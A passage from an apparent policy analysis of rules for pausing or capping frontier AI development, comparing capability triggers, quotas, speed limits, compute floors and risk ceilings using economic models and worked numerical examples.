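That proviso often fails. Thieves may copy a model months before they use it, and a flaw in a widely used system may do no damage until conditions change. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, separate the moment when someone triggers a catastrophe from the moment when it occurs. They compare this to skating on thin ice, where the skater can still turn back between the first crack and the break. In their model, however, the decision-maker doesn't notice when the catastrophe is triggered.

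They call the probability that past advances have already triggered a catastrophe the "legacy" of the past. It falls with each month in which nothing happens. Suppose a developer jumps from 0 to 40 in the example above, and a catastrophe, once triggered, takes 12 months to appear on average. The chance that it crossed the danger level is 40 percent. After m quiet months, the legacy is

0.4e^(−m/12) / (0.6 + 0.4e^(−m/12)).

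| Months since the jump | Probability that a catastrophe is already under way |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 12 | 20% |
| 24 | 8% |
| 36 | 3% |

A developer that has just reached level 40 by climbing one level a month has a legacy of 16 percent. It has the same capability and clean record as the developer that jumped, but most of its advances are old enough that harm would probably have shown by now. Capability no longer determines beliefs about the danger, so a trigger set on capability alone can't be right for both developers. In Liski and Salanié's model, the decision-maker has to track the current level, the highest level ever reached and the legacy.

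The length of a useful pause depends on how quickly harm appears. A 90-day wait, the upper end of Amodei's proposal, would lower the legacy after the jump only from 40 to 34 percent. If harm took an average of one month to appear, the same wait would lower it to 3 percent. A fixed waiting period therefore suits quick harms, such as misuse by customers, much better than slow ones, such as hidden sabotage.

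It is less obvious what a developer should do when the legacy is high. Let π be the legacy and g the gain from a little more capability. Let q be the chance that this extra capability crosses the danger level if nothing has crossed it yet. A catastrophe does damage D, which grows by D′ for each unit of capability in use when it strikes, and φ is a discount for damage that comes late. Where retreating does little to limit the damage, Liski and Salanié's decision-maker stops when

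g = φ × [(1 − π) × q × D + π × D′].

If q × D is 1 and D′ is 0.2, the term in square brackets is 1 when the legacy is zero but only 0.6 when it is 50 percent. Bad news makes going on look less harmful, because a developer that has probably already triggered a catastrophe has less to lose. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In one of their climate examples, a high enough legacy makes it optimal to go on without limit. This reasoning is valid in the model, but it depends on a catastrophe being unavoidable once triggered. If researchers could use the delay to find and fix the problem, the case for going on would be much weaker.

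When retreating does limit the damage, a high legacy calls for more caution. In another of their examples, a decision-maker who has passed the level where exploring stops being worthwhile should cut back if π × φ × D′ is greater than g. With a gain of 1, a D′ of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, this means cutting back if the legacy is above 37 percent. If both developers at level 40 are in this position, the one that jumped should retreat for a while and the one that climbed slowly should stay. If no catastrophe comes, the one that jumped should later return to 40 but go no higher. The passage of time justifies this return even without progress in safety research.

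For AI, retreating would mean switching back to an older model. That would help if the catastrophe came through the model in use, but not if someone had already stolen a copy. Diekert, who assumes that crossing the threshold destroys everything, finds that his one-step result still holds when there is a delay.

Any rule based on the time since the last advance also needs a reliable record of when advances happened. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2024) found that decision-makers who can observe past actions can reconstruct their beliefs and follow the optimal path, while those who can't observe them should act cautiously. A company that trains and uses models in secret deprives outsiders of that record.

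### Learning by waiting and learning by scaling

The delay model combines two ways of learning that *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) separates: learning by waiting, where information comes with time alone, and learning by doing, where it comes from scaling the technology up. Waiting postpones the benefits, and scaling up may commit society to something dangerous. Some information requires both, as when a side effect appears only after a system has run at a certain scale for long enough.

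In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns how dangerous a new technology is only by waiting. The technology may lead to a disaster, and the estimated probability that it will do so falls with each year that passes without one. If a disaster does come, some sectors can't switch back to the old technology. The best policy is for each sector to adopt the new technology once that probability falls below a threshold, which is lower for sectors where the damage would be greater.

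To put invented numbers on this, suppose a sector gains 1 a year by adopting AI, a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year, and the sector has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. If being stuck would cost it 40, it should adopt when

p × 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 < 1,

which means when the probability of a disaster, p, is below 50 percent. A sector that would lose 200 should wait until p is below 10 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes 22 years without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that when potential damage is large and grows with the technology's power, a technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption.

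They assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that wider use speeds up learning. (Gans is a different economist from Gan.) In the first period of his two-period model, if a technology is harmful, society discovers this with a probability equal to the share of the economy that uses it.

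Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 33 percent. If society can learn from use and then withdraw the technology, full adoption in the first period is worth

1 − 3p + 0.9 × (1 − p),

which is positive up to 49 percent. (Gans's printed formula gives a higher cut-off, apparently because of a sign error, but this expression follows his proof.) The prospect of learning justifies accepting an expected loss at first.

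If society can't withdraw the technology, the effect of learning on adoption depends on society's initial belief about harm. At a 25 percent probability of harm, it would adopt fully if it expected to learn nothing, but with learning it should start at 78 percent adoption. At 35 percent, it would not adopt at all without learning, but with learning it should start at 46 percent. Gans summarises the effects on first-period adoption below. An optimist is someone who would adopt even without learning.

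| Source of learning | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More | Optimists less, pessimists more |
| Waiting | No change | Optimists less, pessimists no change |

Both kinds of learning also change the best stopping level in the tipping-point example. Suppose that research will soon reveal exactly where the danger begins, and that the developer earns nothing in the meantime. If it waits at 0 and then climbs to just below the danger level, it ends up at 50 on average, twice the expected value of climbing without that knowledge. If it climbs to 50 first and then waits, the average is only 37.5, because half the time it has already crossed the danger level. Unless waiting destroys more than half of the value, the developer should lower its trigger from 50 to 0 now and raise it once the research reveals the danger level.

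Learning by scaling can raise the trigger at once. Suppose that, with probability w, a developer about to cross the danger level gets a warning in time to stop just short of it. Planning to stop at x if no warning comes is then worth

x − x²/100 + w × x²/200,

which is highest at x = 100/(2 − w). With no warnings, this is the original 50. With a 50 percent chance of a warning it is 67, and with a 90 percent chance it is 91. The chance of catastrophe falls from 50 percent to 33 and then to 9, even though the developer goes further.

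The outcome then depends on whether warnings come. A developer that expects them 90 percent of the time, when they never come, will climb to 91 and face a 91 percent chance of catastrophe. Its expected value is about 8, a third of what it would have had by stopping at 50. Gans's argument for learning through use is good for the harms he mainly has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society can observe and respond to. It is much weaker for a loss of control that might come without a smaller warning first, and the absence of incidents at lower levels doesn't show that a warning would have come.

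### Bostrom's testing model

Bostrom assumes that researchers can safely test a finished system before launch, which avoids the danger of learning by scaling. In this version of his model, they don't know how risky the system is. The chance that launching it immediately would cause a catastrophe is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, with all seven levels equally likely. Safety work lowers the risk quickly at first and more slowly later, as in his earlier model.

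Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The table applies Bayes' rule to the first three tests.

| Tests so far | Average risk without test results | After passing every test | After failing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% | 56% |
| 3 | 26% | 9% | 47% |

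After three tests, two systems with the same amount of safety work can differ more than fivefold in estimated risk. A launch date chosen in advance treats them alike, and so would a capability trigger, because the finished system's capability is the same throughout.

This is a partially observed Markov decision process, meaning that the decision-maker sees only evidence about the true state. Bostrom solves it by working backwards in steps of 0.05 years, or about 18 days. The solution is a policy, which gives a choice to launch or wait for each combination of time and belief. Time matters as well as belief because safety work slows down.

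He concludes that no single launch date is optimal. Systems that keep passing tests launch earlier than those that keep failing. Under the policy, launch usually comes within a year or two unless the initial risk was high. Testing raises expected value compared with the best fixed pause, sometimes by shortening the expected wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

The gains are small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes partly to the tests being infrequent and insensitive. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. A few tests like these would therefore be far too weak to show that a system meets a 1 percent safety threshold.

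The model also assumes that whoever decides on the launch follows the computed policy. Bostrom warns that testing is worth much less if decision-makers are unwilling or unable to act on the results. If a company would launch on the announced date even after three failed tests, the tests can't improve its launch timing, however accurate they are.

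## Do quotas, speed limits and other rules do better than a fixed threshold?

A company that acts on its test results can still take development too far, because it would bear only part of the harm from a mistake. It also sees most of those results before anyone else does. A regulator therefore has to write rules for a company that knows more than the regulator and wants to take development further. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by combining a fixed fee with a quota that sets an absolute cap on development. This result is the strongest theoretical case for capping capability.

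### Why a cap gives the best guarantee

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody can undo its development. As the developer scales up, it privately learns which is true. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether there is anything to learn. Even when the two agree on the probability of harm, the developer wants to scale at least as far as the regulator would. The worst case is the learning process that leads to the worst outcome for the regulator.

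The developer pays the fee once, at the start, so the fee doesn't affect when it stops. Below the quota, the developer is free to stop in response to bad news. Because the developer wants to go further than the regulator, any news bad enough to stop the developer would make the regulator want to stop too. Good news is harder to deal with because it may persuade the developer to continue without being strong enough to persuade the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. The regulator can't distinguish it from well-founded optimism, but the developer must stop at the quota in either case.

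For example, suppose that at capability level l a beneficial technology is worth l to society and a harmful one does l²/20 of harm. The developer gets the whole benefit but bears a tenth of the harm. If the chance of harm is 50 percent, the best level is 10 for society and 100 for the developer. A tax of 0.45 per level would make the developer stop at 10 too, as long as it learns nothing about whether the technology is harmful. Now suppose the developer first runs a private test that catches some harmful technologies and never flags a beneficial one. If the test finds harm, the developer doesn't start. The table gives the level it otherwise reaches and the average value to society, leaving out fees and taxes.

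| Harmful technologies caught | No rule | Tax of 0.45 per level | Quota at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level 100, value −200 | Level 10, value 2.5 | Level 10, value 2.5 |
| 50% | Level 200, value −400 | Level 65, value −20 | Level 10, value 3.75 |
| 90% | Level 1,000, value −2,000 | Level 505, value −385 | Level 10, value 4.75 |

Without a quota, a better test makes outcomes worse, because a developer that passes it becomes more confident and goes much further, and the harmful technologies that the test missed then do far more damage. Under the quota, the same test only helps. Even if the tax revenue counted as a gain, the last tax result would still be about −260.

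In this example, no rule can guarantee society more than the quota does. If the developer learns nothing, society gets at most 2.5 under any rule. The quota guarantees 2.5 because the developer stops short of the quota only when society would want it to.

Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the tax fails in a much wider class of cases. In the worst case, the chance of bad news at each stage is just high enough that hearing none persuades the developer to continue. Losses can then grow without limit as higher capability levels become possible. In one of their examples without any rule, this happens even with a risk-averse developer, as long as the regulator is more than twice as risk-averse. A tax that rises steeply enough with capability prevents such losses, and a quota is the extreme case of such a tax.

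Other ways of using the developer's knowledge have limits too. Asking the developer to report its findings can't raise the guarantee, because in the worst case it has nothing to report. Making it pay for harm afterwards works only up to the amount it can pay, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. In the example, a developer that can pay at most 18 in damages faces the full social cost up to level 20, but beyond that again ignores most of the extra harm.

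The paper's regulator also counts the fee as a gain. In the example, this raises the quota to about 18, the level with the highest combined value to the developer and society. The less the revenue matters compared with the harm, the closer the quota comes to 10.

The guarantee holds however the developer learns, but it assumes that the starting belief about the danger is correct. If the chance of harm were 20 percent instead of 50, society's best quota would be 40, and at 5 percent it would be 190. The theory therefore supports a cap but doesn't determine its level.

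### Moving the cap as the regulator learns

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator learns nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the regulator does learn, the quota should rise or fall only with the regulator's own belief, not with the developer's optimism. This matters for a pause's release conditions. A pause resembles an adaptive quota if it ends when outside evaluators are satisfied, but not if it ends when the company is satisfied, as with Anthropic's pause in November 2026.

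In their 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo add calendar time, so that both scaling and waiting produce information. The rule with the best worst-case outcome is then an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far capability may rise by each date and charges nothing below the cap. The cap rises as fast as the regulator would scale the technology if it ran development itself, using only its own information. A developer may choose to go slower, because having lower capability leaves it better off if bad news arrives. If the developer does go slower, the regulator benefits at least as much, because it is more cautious.

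Suppose the values in the example apply in each of two equally important periods, the chance of harm is 50 percent, and capability can't exceed 100. Suppose also that the regulator will learn for certain after the first period whether the technology is harmful. It should allow only level 5 in the first period, because a harmful technology would go on doing damage in the second. If the technology proves harmless, the cap rises to 100. Otherwise it stays at 5. If the regulator could learn only by watching a system at level 8 or above, the first-period cap would be 8.

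If the regulator had no prospect of learning, the best cap would be 10 in both periods, which is an ordinary hard quota. The quota and the speed limit are therefore the same rule, applied by a regulator who can't expect to learn and by one who can. The speed limit can stay flat for a long time and then jump, so it isn't a constant rate such as one model generation a year.

The 2026 paper's other result concerns time-consistent rules, which are rules the regulator would still want to follow later. A permanent quota of 10 is not time-consistent in the example, because the regulator would want to abandon it on learning that the technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there is a finite number of capability levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee, apart from added payments that change nobody's choices. Other rules with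 the same initial guarantee include payments that make advancing cheaper than waiting, and the regulator does better by removing these payments once development is under way. The result does not address whether a company would keep its promise.

All of this depends on some strong assumptions.

- **One developer.** The model has no competitors, so capping the developer caps the technology. In reality, a cap on one company or country may only change who goes furthest.
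- **Perfect enforcement.** The regulator sees the capability level exactly, and the developer never exceeds the cap.
- **Two possible states.** The technology is either beneficial or harmful. The 2024 result on quotas extends to more than two states, but the 2026 results assume two.
- **A worst-case standard.** The regulator puts no probabilities on how the developer learns. If it knew that the test in the example caught 90 percent of harmful technologies, it would set the quota at 100 and get an average value of 25 instead of 4.75.
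- **A less cautious developer.** If the developer is more cautious than the regulator, its decision to stop no longer shows that the regulator would want to stop.

The worst-case standard is the most debatable, because every improvement in outside testing weakens the case for it.

### What each rule fixes

In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman compared taxing something harmful, such as pollution, with setting a quota on it. A tax fixes the price of each unit but leaves the quantity uncertain, because the regulator doesn't know how much firms will pay to keep polluting. With a quota, the regulator knows the quantity but not how much it will cost firms to meet it. A quota works better when harm rises steeply, so that overshooting does a lot of damage, while a tax works better when each unit does about the same harm.

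Gan applies the same distinction to rules for pacing AI. In the model, safety research doesn't affect the speed of capability research, so a rule that fixes how a developer divides its compute also fixes the dates of the capability milestones. The chance of catastrophe then depends on how productive safety research is. A risk ceiling instead fixes the monthly hazard and leaves the dates uncertain. A ceiling that delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as expected delays it by 25 months at half that productivity and by 52 months at a quarter.

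| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves uncertain | What inspectors have to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard quota | Highest capability | Danger at that level | Capability |
| Speed limit | Highest capability at each date | Danger along the way | Capability over time |
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | Dates of milestones | Chance of catastrophe | What each share of compute is doing |
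| Pause of fixed length | Length of the pause | Chance of catastrophe | That capability research has stopped |
| Lag on the models used for research | Age of those models | Chance of catastrophe | Which models do the research |
| Risk ceiling | Monthly hazard | Length of delay | The hazard itself |
| Capability trigger with a safety release condition | Capability during the pause | Danger at that level, and length of the pause | Capability and safety |

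Under the capability trigger in the last row, nobody knows exactly how dangerous a model at the trigger level is or how long it will take to meet the release condition.

### Gan's comparison of six rules

Gan compares the rules in the scenario described earlier, where an 18-month climb at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Five of the rules delay milestones by about 12 months at most. The compute floors, which set minimum shares, give 25 percent of compute to safety research and leave 7.7 percent for capability research. The lag rule makes the developer do its research with models that are 21 months old. The sixth rule, a safety floor, moves compute from customers to safety research without delaying anything.

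The table shows the change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points. The range covers ten versions of how safety research works, with each rule adjusted for each version. In some versions, research is less productive than expected. In others, knowledge fades as models get stronger, or the danger continues after the climb.

| Rule | Main scenario | Range over ten versions | If safety research achieves nothing |
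|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −58.6 | −71 to −15 | +5.4 |
| Pause, research compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −68 to −21 | −4.9 |
| Safety floor | −29.1 | −44 to −7 | 0 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | −12.3 | −17 to −6 | −3.6 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | −74 to +24 | The climb never ends |
| Lag on research models | −6.8 | −36 to +12 | +16.8 |

The last column shows the effect of slowing down by itself. The compute floors make research about 2.5 times slower, so the climb takes 30 months instead of 18 and the developer spends longer with every dangerous model. The lag does more harm because it slows research most near the end, when the newest models are furthest ahead of the old ones, so the developer spends longest with its most dangerous systems.

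An early pause has the opposite effect, because the developer's compute doubles every six months and lets it climb faster afterwards. The 12-month pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points. Waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard, and the faster climb removes 0.201. With a 36-month climb, the floors and the lag still raise the chance of catastrophe, by 1.7 and 14.5 points respectively, and the early pause still lowers it, by 2.3 points.

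Across the ten versions, the floors and the pause that moves compute to safety are the most reliable. The risk ceiling beats the floors in only two versions, and by no more than three points. It limits the danger in each month but doesn't stop the danger from adding up over time. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months allows a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the chance at full speed. A cap on the total hazard over the whole climb would avoid this.

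These results aren't enough reason to dismiss the ceiling, because the table holds the risk of the full-speed climb at 75 percent in every version, and that risk should be higher when safety research is less productive. If halving productivity raises the risk to 93.5 percent, the same ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent, although the delay is then 33 months.

The other reason is that the result depends heavily on how the developer complies. In the table, the developer slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, and the chance of catastrophe is 64.5 percent. Gan also considers a developer that spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then repeats the original climb while still putting all its spare compute into safety. This developer stays under the same ceiling with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, but serves no customers for 30 months. In a shorter version, the developer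 does safety research for 7.5 months, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose about 4 percent of the value of five years of service. A good ceiling may therefore need a further rule that requires the developer to do safety research early.

The rule settings may not be the best ones, and as with Gan's other figures, the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. Even the direction depends on whether the danger ends with the climb. If it does, slowing down near the top prolongs the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume instead that a harmful technology does damage for as long as it exists, and more at every higher level, so a slower climb never prolongs the danger. Their case for speed limits is therefore stronger if superhuman AI stays dangerous. Gan's results support this. In the version with the most danger after the climb, the lag lowers the chance of catastrophe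 by 30 percentage points instead of 7, and the ceiling by 52 instead of 10.5.

### Could fast catch-up cancel the benefit?

Without any learning, the benefit of an early pause comes entirely from compute overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause and that developers can use all at once afterwards. Critics usually cite this overhang as a reason not to pause. The AI Futures Project warns that it could lead to a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends.

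In Gan's example, the developer resumes with four times the compute it had when it stopped. It advances twice as fast as usual at first and is still about 35 percent faster than usual at the end, so a 12-month pause delays the end of the climb by only five months. The weak point is the assumption that haste doesn't make any step more dangerous. Researchers would have less time to examine each model before building the next.

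A modest increase in danger is enough to cancel the pause's benefit. When safety research achieves nothing, the steps themselves contribute 0.693 of hazard at full speed, which is half the total. The pause reduces the total hazard by 0.173, a quarter of the steps' contribution. If the faster climb raises the steps' total hazard by more than 25 percent, the pause does harm.

A regulator could prevent the catch-up by following the pause with a speed limit. After a year, the developer can match its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest can go to customers or safety. With the speed limit, a pause in which nobody learns anything raises the chance of catastrophe by only 0.7 percentage points. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the same policy lowers it by 60 points, provided that research compute moves to safety during the pause. Few other options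 combine such a small possible increase in risk with such a large possible reduction. If research achieves nothing, a pause without a speed limit does slightly better, but only if haste is harmless.

### Pausing now or when a condition is met

A capability trigger produces a conditional pause, whereas an unconditional pause starts at once or on a fixed date. In 2023, an open letter called for an unconditional pause on "giant AI experiments". Koh and Sanguanmoo consider it premature in hindsight, because stronger systems haven't caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. The learning is a good argument, but the lack of significant harm is weak evidence, because even a gamble with a 5 or 10 percent chance of disaster usually turns out well.

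Waiting for a condition to be met before pausing lets researchers study stronger models and gives society experience with AI in everyday use. Clearer evidence of danger may increase support for pausing, so the pause could last longer than one that starts before most people see a reason for it. An unconditional pause could also end before the danger arrives.

An unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game than one triggered by a capability test, and it can't fail because a test missed the danger. Its supporters add that international agreements take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for the trigger before they start building institutions will be too late. This is a strong argument for starting negotiations now, but it doesn't necessarily justify pausing now. One compromise is to schedule a pause for a fixed date and cancel it only if a working agreement is in place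 by then.

Suppose a pause loses 1 unit of value, the coming models have a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and pausing if they are dangerous prevents a loss of 20 units. An unconditional pause is worth 0.2 × 20 − 1, or 3. With perfect tests, a conditional pause is worth 0.2 × (20 − 1), or 3.8, because no pause happens when the models are safe. That advantage disappears if the condition fails to trigger a pause in more than 21 percent of the dangerous cases. If the loss prevented is 200 units, the maximum failure rate drops to 2 percent.

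The case for a conditional pause is therefore good for serious but limited harms and much weaker for extinction, where even a small failure rate outweighs the benefit of pausing only when triggered. The case is weaker still if progress is speeding up, as Anthropic's figures for mid-2026 suggest, because a late trigger may then leave little time to act. In Gan's main scenario, pausing near the end of the rise in capabilities increases the total danger.

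A mixed policy avoids some of this conflict. Governments could set up monitoring, compute quotas and legal powers unconditionally, and make only the full pause conditional. This still requires reliable tests, but less would go wrong if the tests came late.

### Which rule suits which assumptions?

The best rule depends mostly on who learns what, how productive safety research is, and whether the danger ends with the climb.

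| Assumptions | Best-supported rule |
|---|---|
| The developer learns privately and wants to go further; the regulator can't learn and wants a worst-case guarantee | Hard quota |
| As above, but the regulator learns over time | Adaptive speed limit |
| The regulator can estimate how good the developer's tests are | A higher quota than the worst case allows |
| Each extra unit of capability does about the same harm, and the developer can pay for it | Tax or liability |
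| Safety research is probably productive, but nobody knows how productive, and dates have to be predictable | Compute floors, or an early pause that moves research compute to safety |
| Safety research achieves little, the danger ends with the climb, and fast catch-up is safe | Early pause |
| As above, but fast catch-up is dangerous | No slowdown |
| Outsiders can measure hazard, and a long delay is affordable | Risk ceiling, with safety research done early |
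| Tests rarely miss the danger, and a pause can start quickly | Capability trigger |
| Tests may well miss an extreme danger | Pause on a fixed date |

A fixed capability threshold is best only in the first row, where the regulator never expects to learn anything. Regulators who can learn should write into the rule how the threshold can be revised, and someone other than the developer should make that decision.

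## How could the trigger level be computed and justified?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This approach can make a capability trigger stricter than necessary, for instance if attackers have no access to the model. It also gives no basis for choosing one trigger level over another.

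A proper calculation of the trigger level can start from the benefits of continuing to scale, the level of risk that society will tolerate, or what safety research can deliver in the time available.

### Weighing the next gain against its danger

The cost-benefit calculation is the one-step comparison from optimal stopping, applied to very small steps. A developer should stop at the capability level where

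hazard of the next gain × what a catastrophe would destroy = benefit of the next gain.

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts numbers on this. In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year it also has a constant chance, δ, of killing everyone. The stake is v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Another year of AI growth is worthwhile if

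δ × v < 10 percent.

If δ is 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent and society should never start. If δ is 1 percent, the left side is 6 percent and society should start. It should eventually stop, because v rises as people get richer and value extra consumption less relative to staying alive.

The speed of that rise depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while at γ = 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit however much people consume.

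The middle columns of the table give Jones's results for a risk of 1 percent a year. The last two columns change only the risk, using invented numbers. Each capability level still adds as much consumption as one of Jones's years, but the risk per level starts at 0.1 percent and doubles with every level.

| Curvature (γ) | Constant risk: years before stopping | Growth in consumption | Total risk accepted | Doubling risk: levels before stopping | Total risk accepted |
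|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 4.0 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 3.5 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 3.1 | 1.1% |

With constant risk, the answer depends almost entirely on γ. It is also very sensitive to δ, and Jones calls his values for δ "completely made up". At γ = 1, raising δ from 1 to 1.5 percent cuts the 40 years to less than 7.

When risk rises steeply, γ has little effect on the trigger, so people with quite different values could agree on nearly the same one. But they would first have to agree on the hazard. If the starting risk were ten times lower, the trigger would move up by about three levels, far more than any change in γ would move it.

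Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society adopts AI once and faces the whole extinction risk at that moment. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. Halving mortality here means raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
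| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The second row shows why unlimited wealth is worth so little. At γ = 2, well-being today is 6 on a scale whose upper limit is 7. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, a risk of one in seven cancels the gain from unlimited wealth. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver about half of that gain, so the acceptable risk is one in fourteen. The value of longer life has no such limit, because it is measured in the same units as the risk of death.

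Bostrom builds his simplest calculation on that last point. As in his timing model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If success brought 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 percent. With 3 percent discounting, it is 44 percent even with the 1,400 years.

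None of these figures can serve as a trigger level, because the calculation compares launching now with never launching. A developer that can wait while safety improves has a better alternative than never launching. Under Bostrom's timing rule, described earlier, it should wait until the risk falls to 19 percent if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

The sum also leaves out everyone not yet born. Suppose that, without superintelligence, future generations would live 100,000 years of life for every person alive today, and that a successful launch would not change this. The condition becomes

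(1 − x) × (1,400 + 100,000) > 40 + 100,000,

and the limit falls to 1.3 percent. But if success also doubled the amount of future life, for example by preventing other catastrophes, the limit would be 50 percent. Jones finds a similar split. With γ = 2 and unlimited wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because longer lives mean many more people alive in later centuries.

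So counting future generations favours caution only when they would do about as well without the technology, or when waiting makes a later launch safer. Waiting seems likely to make a later launch of AI safer, at least for a while.

Jones leaves safety research out of the model. Houlden's blog post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* adds the option of a pause. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had found only local optima, and pausing was in fact optimal in some cases. A developer that looks only one step ahead makes the same error.

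In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. A pause that reliably removed one percentage point of risk could therefore be worthwhile even if it was very expensive. The weak point is the value of life used in this calculation, which describes how people trade money against small risks to themselves and may not apply to a risk that everyone dies together.

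### Starting from a tolerated risk

A regulator can avoid putting a value on the benefits by deciding how much risk is acceptable and working back to a capability level. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung set out this method in 2024. They call the limit on acceptable risk a "risk threshold". One such threshold might be that the chance of criminals using the system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The regulator then builds a risk model, which maps the steps from a capability to actual harm, and looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk crosses the threshold.

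They recommend that companies use the risk ceiling to help set capability triggers, and then rely mainly on the triggers. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, and a company that has to stay under a ceiling has a reason to produce low risk estimates. US nuclear regulators similarly use overall safety goals to decide which requirements power plants must meet.

Safety rules in other industries give some idea of how much risk societies tolerate. According to Koessler and colleagues, American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate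 to the benefit. The cost-benefit calculation suits that middle band.

The AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent existential risk a month adds up to 11 percent over a year for each company, more than a thousand times the British limit for a nuclear plant. The Project may be right that a stricter number is unachievable for now, but then its number reflects what seems feasible and is little evidence of how much risk people would accept.

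### From a benchmark score to expected losses

Since 2025, the research organisation SaferAI has tried to build the risk models. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered one step of a cyberattack: whether a criminal group already inside a large company's systems succeeds in creating and deploying malware.

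The researchers showed security experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest one its AI could solve. The chance was 25 percent without AI, 30 to 35 percent with models of the time such as OpenAI's o1, and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve every Cybench task.

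If a regulator will tolerate a 50 percent chance at this step, no benchmark score would trigger a pause on the lowest of the final estimates, while on the highest a model could pass the limit well before it solved the hardest task. The experts disagreed widely, and only seven of them answered every question. The researchers had to drop the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

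Later in 2025 the group extended the approach to whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts worked on one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

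That model starts with the hardest task an AI can complete on each of two benchmarks. For each task, the nine experts estimated how many groups would attack, how often, how likely each necessary step was to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack would do. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in the range. A computer then repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and calculated

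groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success = yearly loss.

The result is a distribution of yearly losses for each pair of scores. To set a trigger, a regulator would find the scores at which losses reach the tolerated amount, then perhaps subtract a safety margin.

An invented example shows how uncertainty in each factor multiplies. Suppose 50 groups make 20 attempts a year each, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success at the malware step from 25 percent to between 40 and 65 percent, and changes nothing else, the expected loss rises to between $32 million and $52 million. But AI may affect all four factors. If the estimate for each could be 1.5 times too high or too low, the total could be off by a factor of about five in either direction.

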